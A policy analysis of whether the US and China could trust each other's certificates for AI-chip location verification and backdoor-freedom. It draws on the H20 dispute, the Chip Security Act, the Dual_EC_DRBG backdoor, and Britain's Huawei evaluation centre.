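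Under a treaty, by contrast, Beijing would lose nothing, and might gain, if CNITSEC wrongly assured the United States that nobody in China could defeat the location check. CNITSEC could therefore be credible about one kind of attack but not the other, even if the same staff tested both with the same equipment.

| Claim about a Chinese AI chip | Use to an American verifier |
|---|---|
| Chinese state bodies are likely to buy it | Good, because the list influences their purchases |
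| Its maker can produce and maintain it without foreign help | Some; Beijing needs to know this but may like to exaggerate it |
| It resists attacks by foreigners | Some, but the grade does not show how hard anyone tried |
| Its owner cannot copy the location key | None without evidence that others can check |
| It is no faster than its maker declares | Little, because the published criteria do not mention it |
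| It contains no hidden channel to Beijing | None |

The first claim is useful because American officials who want to estimate how much computing power China has, and where, could use the lists to learn which models to look for. But they would have to establish exactly which chip a listing covers. Huawei, for example, has sold several versions of the Ascend 910, made first by TSMC and later by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

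The last claim would matter if a treaty put Chinese-made verification devices into American data centres. The United States, as the host state, would then need to have the claim that the devices are harmless checked, and a certificate from an arm of the MSS would be almost worthless for that purpose.

CNITSEC could make its work more useful by publishing its test plans and raw measurements, so that American engineers could repeat the tests on their own samples. A Chinese finding that a Chinese chip had failed would be even more useful, because it would go against Beijing's interest. But CNITSEC publishes passing results, and the 2021 rules forbid giving details of undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that discovered how to copy a Huawei chip's location key would apparently break the law if it told the American verifier before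 the flaw became public. A treaty that relied on Chinese laboratories would have to exempt such findings from the ban.

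## Whether a state under export controls would accept the controlling state's certificate

A Chinese certificate is of little use to American officials when Beijing would gain from its being wrong. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American certificates. For them it is more pressing, because Washington already decides which AI chips Chinese companies may buy and may soon decide how companies must track the chips they export. Suppose an American agency, or a laboratory under its authority, certified that a chip reports its location and does nothing else. A short argument suggests that China would not believe it:

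1. American agencies could gain from a hidden function in chips that China uses.
2. A certificate from those agencies, or from laboratories under their authority, is the main evidence that there is no such function.
3. The Chinese buyer cannot fully check the chip itself.
4. China will therefore reject the harmlessness claim.

The argument is a fairly good guide to what Chinese officials would believe, but a poor guide to what Chinese companies would buy.

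### What American agencies could gain from a hidden function

A hidden channel into Chinese data centres could give American intelligence agencies the weights of Chinese models (the numbers a model learns in training) and the data those models process. A hidden shutdown command could disable much of China's AI computing at the start of a war.

Some American legislators openly want part of this. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have had the Commerce Department study "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster now plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, checked before the chip could connect. These functions would be declared, but a Chinese official can reasonably conclude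 that people in Washington want the power to switch chips off.

Nvidia probably does not want a backdoor in its chips, because it would lose its foreign customers if anyone found one. An intelligence agency has less reason to avoid one, since it would not bear that loss, and it might not tell the company. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document with photographs of the agency's staff opening a parcel to plant a device in a Cisco router on its way to a customer. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. A truthful certificate for the router as it left the factory would not have protected the customer, because the router was intercepted afterwards.

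A better objection is that American companies run enormous numbers of H100s, which are faster than the H20 but closely related to it, so a backdoor in the shared design would expose them too. An agency that cared about their security would hesitate to add one, but the best-known case of a suspected backdoor in an American standard suggests that the NSA was willing to take this risk.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

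NIST approved the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 and stopped recommending it in 2014. The generator turns a short secret, called its state, into a long stream of numbers that nobody should be able to predict. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

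Write *x*(*A*) for the horizontal coordinate of a point *A*. From a state *s*, the generator computed a new state and an output:

*s*′ = *x*(*sP*), output = *x*(*s*′*Q*) with 16 bits removed.

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper with *d* who sees an output can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to recover the point *s*′*Q*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *s*′*P*, and *x*(*s*′*P*) is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper can then predict every later number and any keys made from those numbers.

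NIST did not explain in its standard where the values of *P* and *Q* came from. The standard allowed manufacturers to generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to be certified under FIPS 140. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew *d*, the number relating the two points, could predict the generator's output. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported on leaked NSA documents about the agency's efforts to shape the standard, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made this generator the default in RSA's software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published *d*, so the case against the NSA remains circumstantial, though most cryptographers find it convincing.

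The most important lesson for Beijing is that an honest certificate can cover a product with a backdoor. A laboratory could truthfully certify that a product implemented the standard correctly, with the right values of *P* and *Q*. The certificate would also have confirmed that the product contained the suspected backdoor, because the problem lay in the requirements against which the laboratory tested.

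American companies and agencies were among the users of certified products. The NSA may have thought the backdoor safe for them because nobody else knew *d*. If so, it overlooked the risk that someone could replace *Q*. In 2015 the American company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator with a different *Q*. Outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. An agency considering a backdoor today has more reason to fear that someone else will take it over.

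The case is also about twenty years old, and NIST has since let outside experts review its conduct. They recommended that it be free to reject the NSA's advice. Shumow and Ferguson could warn of the weakness within about a year because the formula was public. Nvidia does not publish its circuits, so a similar weakness in a chip would probably take longer to find.

An American certificate loses much of its value once Chinese officials think the certifier might approve a chip that has a backdoor. They can disregard American certificates without believing that most are false, and the evidence here does not show that most are.

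### The H20 dispute

China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 began with American policy. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with export controls, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025. After it lifted the block in July, Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more in China, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

Meanwhile, support for tracking exported chips was growing in Washington. Representatives Huizenga and Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in late July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that officials explore location verification with the industry. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) quotes the plan and a warning that China's Ministry of State Security issued on 21 July. The ministry wrote that some foreign chips might have backdoors that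 manufacturers could activate with specific signals. It suggested that people in key confidential posts could use domestic chips and operating systems.

The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia ten days later. It relied on the American proposals and on American AI experts it did not name, as Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also reported. The laws the agency cited allow regulators to summon a company when they discover significant risks, but the agency published no technical finding of its own.

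Nvidia denied the charge the same day, telling reporters that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then demanded "convincing security proofs". On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. The post gave a reason why Nvidia would not want a backdoor, but it gave Chinese engineers nothing to test. Nobody had said what would count as a convincing proof, though, and no laboratory has an accepted way to prove that a chip has no backdoor.

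The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs estimates that a company would likely be fined no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron had failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary. In that case, too, the regulator announced serious security problems without publishing the technical details.

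China also had reasons unrelated to backdoors to discourage use of the H20. American officials had publicly described it as a fourth-rate product and argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth, and Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose after these remarks. A government that believed Nvidia's denial might still have discouraged the chip to protect Huawei or gain leverage in trade talks. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a state under export controls would refuse the controlling state's certificate.

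The regulator's claim that Nvidia's chip-tracking technology was mature has held up better than its claim about remote shutdown, which still lacks public evidence. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) reported in December that Nvidia had built software to show which country a chip was in and had been demonstrating it privately for months. Nvidia's denial did not mention location, and optional software is not a backdoor, so the denial and the tracking claim can both be true.

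### Who would assess mechanisms under the Chip Security Act

During the H20 dispute, China had no American certificate to accept or reject, only Nvidia's assurances. The closest equivalent came in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to require that an independent laboratory in the United States test chips such as the H200 before their export to China. But the laboratory checks only what the US government wants to know, which is whether the chip's performance is within the export limits.

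The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 5 December 2026, would produce more official evidence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), and Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a companion bill (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*). In June Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was stalled on its own version, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Banking chairman now supports including the chip bills in the final package, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected to appear this month.

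The text has changed considerably since the summons.

| | May 2025 bill | Huizenga's June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification in every covered chip, within 180 days | Any approved way to detect illegal diversion, within one year |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Commerce is under no direction to require a kill switch |
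| New hardware | No limit | Commerce is under no direction to mandate location checks that need it |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them |
| Protecting the user | Commerce must prioritise confidentiality | Commerce must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks |

Most of these changes should make the mechanisms less alarming to a foreign buyer. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the longer deadlines. The preference for software and firmware helps buyers because they can inspect software more easily than circuits, but the maker can also change software more easily after the inspection.

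Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would assess the mechanisms after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would also have to seek the views of chip companies, universities, federally funded research centres and experts in security and privacy. The results would go to Congress within 210 days, possibly with a classified annex. Foreign buyers could presumably comment during the public consultation but would have no say in the findings.

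A Chinese official would thus be reading an assessment by the department that controls the exports, written with advice from the department that contains the NSA. Some of the findings might be secret, and most of the assessment would concern whether the mechanisms detect smuggling. American certification would be the main official evidence that the mechanisms are harmless only because there would be little other evidence, and Beijing would have good reason to discount it.

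### What a buyer can contain without trusting the chip

A buyer that cannot rule out a hidden function can still make it harder to use. Spying requires sending data out, and a remote shutdown requires sending a command in. A military laboratory can run its chips on a network with no outside connection, and a company can record all the traffic that leaves its data centre.

These precautions work less well for a cloud company, whose customers send it programs and data all day. An American agency could rent time on the chips through a front company and hide the command in an ordinary-looking job. Isolating the network protects secrets better than it protects against sabotage, because a command could still arrive in a software update or a downloaded model, or the chip could be designed to fail on a certain date.

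It also defeats the location check, since the chip must exchange messages with a landmark server. A cautious buyer might allow only those messages, but they can carry hidden information. The server sends a random-looking number, called a challenge, and one particular number could be a shutdown command. The host cannot choose the number itself, because the timing shows that the chip is near the landmark only if the host cannot predict the challenge. Otherwise, a computer near the landmark could reply with an answer prepared in advance while the chip was a thousand kilometres away.

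The chip's answers could also leak data. If each answer had room for 256 hidden bits and the server queried the chip once an hour, the chip could leak about 280 kilobytes a year. This is more than enough for a set of passwords or encryption keys but far too little for a large model's weights. A hundred thousand chips could together leak 28 gigabytes a year, which is enough for a small model.

A buyer cannot fully check a chip, but many buyers do not need to. Monitoring its network can considerably protect an internet company that mainly worries about losing its model weights, but not a government that worries about losing all its chips on the same day.

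### Buying what one distrusts

A buyer can disbelieve a certificate and still buy the chip. Let *A* be the chip's advantage in value over the best alternative, *b* the probability that it contains a backdoor that someone will use, and *H* the harm if they do. Buying makes sense as long as *A* is greater than *bH*. If an American chip is worth $15,000 more to a company than a Chinese one and the company puts *b* at 20%, it should buy unless it would lose more than $75,000 per chip if someone used the backdoor. The loss would probably be smaller than that for a company that recommends videos, but it could be much larger for a laboratory that designs missiles.

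The harm to the country can also exceed the harm to each company. If one company's chips fail, its customers can go to a competitor, unless every competitor's chips fail at the same time. Each company has little reason to consider the risk of such a shared failure when it decides what to buy, so a government may forbid purchases that its companies want to make.

Chinese policy since the summons mostly fits this account. In August 2025 the authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for work related to government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported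 that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

The policy then became less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the chip in. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the import of several hundred thousand H200s, mainly for large internet companies. In May China published its first list of approved AI chips, all of them Chinese, which steers state buyers away from Nvidia. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China, although Washington still allowed some sales.

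China's approvals of the H200 in January are the best evidence against the argument that a state under export controls would refuse the controlling state's certificate. No American agency had certified that the chip was harmless, and it is closely related to the H20, which the Chinese regulator had called a security risk six months earlier. Chinese officials either thought a backdoor was unlikely or thought the computing power was worth the risk. The H20 was easier to refuse because it carried the same risk and offered much less computing power.

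Smuggling is evidence of the same kind. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Someone who buys a smuggled computer gets no certificate or warranty and cannot know who has opened it on the way. Many Chinese buyers evidently want the chips enough to accept this. They might be less willing to accept a chip that reports its location, because the report could expose them and their supplier.

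### Fleet Intelligence and chips already abroad

The United States has an easier task before export, because its own laboratories can examine a new chip in California and American officials have no reason to suspect those laboratories of working for China. But after export, the function claim has to remain true for years in a data centre whose owner may want it to be false.

A certificate issued before export becomes less reliable with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone in China learns to copy the location key from a certain type of chip. The chance that nobody has done so after five years is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. A successful method would probably work on every chip of that type, so examining more of them before export would not help much.

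Nvidia monitors chips in use through its Fleet Intelligence software, which it decided on 30 November to require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use. According to Nvidia, customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The software is free, according to Martin, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that it judges location from server data and communication delays. Some customers already had a strong incentive to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

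Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells each year. Smugglers are unlikely to install the software, so the main sign of smuggling will be chips that stop reporting, such as chips registered to a provider in Malaysia. Investigators then have to find out whether the provider moved, sold or switched off the chips. The software's reports are also only as reliable as the keys inside the chips, and Nvidia has published no independent evaluation of how well those keys are protected against an owner with a laboratory.

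The same announcement will not help Nvidia in Beijing. The company also created a national security team of people with government experience to work with the American intelligence community. This may be a sensible way to catch smugglers, but it gives Chinese regulators something much stronger to quote against the company than anything they had in July 2025.

Nvidia has not won Washington's trust either. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Chairman Tim Scott asks whether "supposedly American companies" can hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. Neither government is likely to accept Nvidia's word alone about where its chips are, since American senators suspect the company of putting Chinese sales first and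 Chinese regulators suspect it of serving the American government.

Physical checks would give American officials evidence that does not depend on the chips' keys. Nvidia already inspects some customers' sites after delivery. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest owner move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. Such inspections would be difficult in China, where American officials can visit a buyer only if the Chinese commerce ministry agrees.

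The Commerce Department could also ask owners to return randomly chosen chips, which American laboratories could examine for signs of tampering. An owner who had destroyed a chip to extract its key could claim that it had broken down, which would be hard to dispute because AI chips fail often. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days. If all those faults had been permanent, the failure rate would be about 6% a year. At that rate, 600 chips could break down each year in a data centre with 10,000 without arousing suspicion. The rules would therefore have to require owners to return broken chips too.

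Huizenga's text addresses some of these problems. It would let the Commerce Department require companies to report tampering and cases in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. When considering stronger mechanisms, the department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That estimate would be more useful than a simple pass, because officials could compare it with the price of smuggled chips. If it cost $50 million to learn to copy the key and $100 to apply the method to each chip, the attack would be too expensive for a smuggler with a thousand chips but cheap for a government that wanted a million.

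### What changes when the host state has signed a treaty

China can refuse American chips under the present controls, but its refusal does the United States little harm. Although Nvidia loses sales, the controls still serve their purpose of limiting China's computing power. The Commerce Department therefore has no strong reason to make its certificates credible to China. Under a treaty, the United States would need China to accept the mechanism to verify anything, so China could demand conditions for accepting it.

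Some of those terms could be technical. China could limit the reports to the country or region where a chip is, instead of its exact location. It could insist on digital signatures that have only one valid answer to each challenge, so that a chip could not hide data in its replies. It could also refuse any firmware update that its own experts had not examined, although this would delay repairs that the United States wanted.

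China might also demand that American data centres use the same mechanism, reasoning that the United States would not put a backdoor in its own computers. Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason not to rely on this. If only the NSA knew the secret that opened the backdoor, it could install the same device in both countries and expect that nobody else could use the backdoor. Equal treatment would protect China more if China also helped design the mechanism, so that neither side held a secret the other lacked.

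The treaty could also settle what happens when someone finds an undeclared function. A buyer under export controls can stop ordering chips, but it still has the ones it installed. A treaty could give the host state the right to disconnect a suspect mechanism while both sides investigated, provided inspectors could watch the chips in the meantime. An American certificate would still be necessary, but mainly for the American side, since the Senate would want to know the mechanism worked before approving the treaty.

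## Reviewing a rival's product oneself

A state that doubts a foreign certificate can itself examine the product with the vendor's help, or supervise a body that does. It then has little reason to worry that the evaluator is lying. But the vendor has to reveal its secrets to a government that may want to copy its products or break into them. The fullest record of such an arrangement comes from Britain, where staff cleared by the government have examined Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2010.

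### Who ran Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain in the mid-2000s through a contract to upgrade BT's network. BT at first managed the risk with support from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The UK Government (2013) told Parliament that a separate centre became necessary only when Huawei won contracts with other operators. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

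Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for all its work. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) explains how the government still kept control. The centre's first duty was to meet GCHQ's requirements, and its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Its managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

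Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned about Huawei "effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, or at least supervise them more closely.

Kim Darroch, the prime minister's National Security Adviser, rejected the first idea and accepted the second. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he argued that Huawei's own employees could see all its code and question its engineers, whereas outsiders would face the company's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He called Huawei's cooperation exemplary. But later reports revealed that Huawei was then giving the centre only part of its source code, so even its own employees there lacked the full access Darroch described.

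### The oversight board and the audit

On Darroch's recommendation, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could decide if it failed to. Huawei's members agreed to every report from 2015 to 2021 for which the text records a vote, including the very critical ones. Their agreement is some evidence that the findings were accurate, though the members could not have stopped GCHQ from publishing them.

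GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers and assessed its technical competence each year. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the list of products to examine. Huawei therefore paid the evaluators but, unlike a manufacturer that hires a commercial laboratory, could not choose them.

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, at the government's expense and with security-cleared auditors. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and Huawei's cooperation. They did not assess the quality of the technical work, or whether anyone could get into the building or its computers without permission. A clean audit could therefore show that Huawei's managers had not interfered through official channels, but it could not rule out secret access by Huawei to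 the centre's files.

The problems they found were mostly small. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei had received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC and the operators did. The centre changed its software to stop this happening again. Huawei had also been late in delivering five of 30 requested pieces of hardware. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), six of nine were late, although the board thought the delays had not harmed the centre's work. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

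### What the annual reports found

The centre grew to about 40 staff and examined far more products than in its early years. Its work led to these verdicts:

| Year of the work | Product evaluations | Source code matched to the product | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | None; the centre had only part of the code | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | One product | Limited assurance |
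| 2018 | 39 | Tests on four pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds (compiled versions) | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality; better assurance expected under a new law |

The board was most confident when it wrote its first report, when the centre had examined the fewest products and did not have all the code. Its confidence fell as the evaluators learned more. A rival reading such verdicts would need to know how much the evaluators had seen, because a favourable verdict can result from a shallow examination.

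In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board described in detail the software of a Huawei 4G base station. An early release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in a later release, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying and formatting data in memory. In the part of the base station that handled outside connections, about one in eight calls to copying and formatting functions used an unsafe one. Some code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer might think the programmers had followed the rule.

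The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better work by the centre and to some particularly badly written components. The worst flaws of 2019 were in broadband equipment code that processed messages from users. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, but the board had seen no credible plan for the money.

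The NCSC did not believe that these defects resulted from Chinese state interference. This is plausible, since many products showed the same kinds of carelessness. But a deliberate flaw would be hard to notice among hundreds of accidental ones, and a Chinese spy who knew about the accidental ones would have little need to add another. The centre's failure to find a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that there was none, though it did find very good evidence of poor engineering.

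### Matching the reviewed code to the deployed software

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the file the equipment runs. If Huawei had shown the centre harmless source code and then sold equipment with a binary made from different code, the review would have been worthless. The centre tried to rule this out by compiling the source code itself and comparing the result with Huawei's binary. The two files could differ, since a compiler may, for example, record the time in the file, but the centre had to be able to explain the differences.

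It first tried this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in 2016 to provide the rest. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* records that the company finished three months early, and that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

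Having the complete source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei itself could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Its build computers still held files from earlier work. Some compilers were out of date or gave different results from the same code, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of tampering, because builds that no one has tampered with can also differ.

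By early 2018 the centre and Huawei had got one broadband product to compile consistently. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software missing from their networks. The centre verified eight builds in 2019, but only through special projects, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain this. Huawei was also supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, and the centre had to examine each version.

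The board offered only limited assurance from 2018 onwards, at first because nobody could trace the reviewed code to the software in use. From 2019 it also cited the poor quality of the code and the lack of a credible plan to improve it. It could offer this limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects well enough for the NCSC to direct repairs in an emergency.

Even a perfect match between the binaries would not have ruled out a backdoor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If the centre and Huawei had used the same corrupted compiler, their binaries would have matched and both would have contained the backdoor. The UK Government's later *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* would have let operators keep using Huawei equipment only if the centre received the equipment and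 whatever information the NCSC specified, including about the tools used to make it.

### Why Britain removed Huawei in 2020

In January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, the British government still allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, the part that connects phones to masts, and excluded it only from the network's core and other sensitive parts. The United States then tightened its sanctions. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

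The new American rule of 15 May restricted Huawei's access to chips it had designed itself, if their makers used American technology. In its analysis, the NCSC expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' processors or to try to make chips without American tools. It doubted that Huawei could redesign its products safely, given its record. It compared making chips without American tools to a task that takes decades, and thought the centre might never gain confidence in equipment made with new and untested tools.

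The American export control also threatened to stop Britain, a US ally, from examining Huawei's products at the centre. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei could apparently no longer send it the affected equipment, designs or binaries. Huawei and the NCSC got around this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company.

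The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives US sanctions as the reason for the ban and mentions no backdoor. The exceptions to the ban support this account. Operators could keep equipment from before the sanctions for years, and broadband companies could keep buying from Huawei for a time because they had only one other established supplier. The long deadline alone is weak evidence, since the NCSC thought a hasty removal would endanger the networks. But a government that had just found a backdoor would hardly have let broadband companies keep buying. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also attributes the decision more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to a rethink of technical security.

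Ministers were also under pressure from the American government and many Conservative members of parliament to exclude Huawei. The centre's findings mattered too, because they were the NCSC's main reason for doubting that Huawei could redesign its products safely. Those findings had not been enough to exclude the company while its supply chain was stable.

The government made the removal a legal requirement in October 2022, when it sent orders to 35 operators, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Outsiders can no longer see the centre's results, because Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the annual reports have not been published since 2021. The board has also closed. The responsible department says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government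 shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Reviews for Russia, China and Kaspersky's customers

Other governments have reviewed foreign products on a smaller scale, usually by reading source code on the vendor's premises. Russia made such reviews a condition of selling security products to many state bodies. Reuters reported in June 2017 that companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP had agreed to them. Reviewers typically worked in secure rooms where they could read the code but not copy or change it.

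That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let the Russian company Echelon review ArcSight, software the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Echelon, which had close ties to the Russian military, did the work for a Russian defence agency. HPE said the review had taken place under its supervision outside Russia and that no code had left the building. Reviewers could still remember any flaws they found, and Echelon's head said he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, though only after telling the developer.

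The review earned ArcSight the certificate that HPE needed to sell it to the Russian state. Reuters found no cyberattack that had relied on a source-code review, but Symantec still stopped allowing governments to review its code. The country most worried about the ArcSight review was another customer, the United States, where Congress in 2018 required the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose certain foreign reviews of their products.

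Microsoft has let China inspect Windows source code since 2003 through CNITSEC, the evaluation centre with ties to Chinese intelligence. This may have helped Microsoft keep its Chinese government customers for a while, but it did not settle their doubts. China barred Windows 8 from new central government computers in 2014, and its later procurement rules favoured domestic operating systems. Those rules also served to build up Chinese software companies, an aim Microsoft could not have met by being more open.

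After the American government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, the Russian antivirus company opened a series of "transparency centres", the first in Switzerland. Visitors could read the source code and past updates, and could also compile the software to check that it matched what customers received. The United States nevertheless banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, and updates to it from that September. The Commerce Department cited Russia's legal power over the company and the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer. Kaspersky complained that the department had ignored its offer of independent checks. But like Huawei's Spanish certificate, those checks could not cover updates that the company might later be ordered to send out.

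Short visits are also a much weaker form of review than Britain's. The staff in Banbury kept Huawei's code for years and built their own software to scan all of it. The board wrote that the staff could not have analysed such large products effectively without that software. Someone reading code on a vendor's screen for a few weeks could miss most of what the Banbury staff found.

### Who learns of a flaw first

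From 2012 the centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the details so that British operators could protect themselves first, as it did in 2019. This was reasonable for Britain, but Huawei was selling equipment in about 140 countries by 2013, and customers elsewhere remained exposed while an arm of GCHQ knew about the flaw and Huawei could not yet fix it.

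GCHQ could have used such knowledge for spying. Documents leaked in 2014 showed that the NSA, its closest partner, had broken into Huawei's network, partly to learn how to exploit the company's products in other countries. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre's findings this way, but nobody outside the agency could check, because the auditors examined only whether the centre was independent of Huawei.

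A state that reviews a product itself can trust the result, but other states have no more reason to accept it than to accept any other government's certificate. The vendor's risk depends on how many flaws the reviewers find and how quickly the vendor can fix them. Huawei could usually send out a patch, and it received years of expert testing in return for taking the risk.

### Reviewing an AI chip's security processor

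Suppose Chinese engineers wanted to review the security processor that holds the location key in an Nvidia chip, using a centre like the one in Banbury. Matching its firmware to the source code would be easier than matching a base station's software, because there is much less of it. Nvidia would have to make its builds repeatable from the start. The reviewers could then compile the firmware and compare it with the version on the chip, leaving aside Nvidia's digital signature, which they could not reproduce.

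Checking the circuits would still require destructively examining randomly chosen chips. Nvidia could not patch a flaw in the circuits or in the permanent start-up code, so whatever the reviewers learned about such a flaw would stay useful for as long as the chips were in service.

The two sides' interests would also differ from those in Britain, where the NCSC and Huawei both wanted the equipment to be hard to break into, at least in British networks. China could gain from a way to copy the location key. If the reviewers had a 30% chance of finding a method that Nvidia had missed, and a 50% chance of then keeping it secret, there would be a 15% risk that China could secretly defeat the location check. The review would not add all of this risk, because China can already buy chips and take them apart. Access to the design would mainly make the search faster and cheaper.

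American engineers reviewing a Huawei chip under a treaty would have a different conflict of interest. They would want Huawei to fix any flaw that let the chip's owner copy the key, but might not report one that gave American spies access.

The parties could lower these risks by reviewing the design before the factory makes any chips, while the designer can still correct it. The verifying state's experts should attack it first, so the host state's reviewers have fewer flaws left to find. It would also help if chips in other sensitive systems did not use the security processor's design, since a flaw would otherwise endanger those systems too, as American officials feared with ArcSight.

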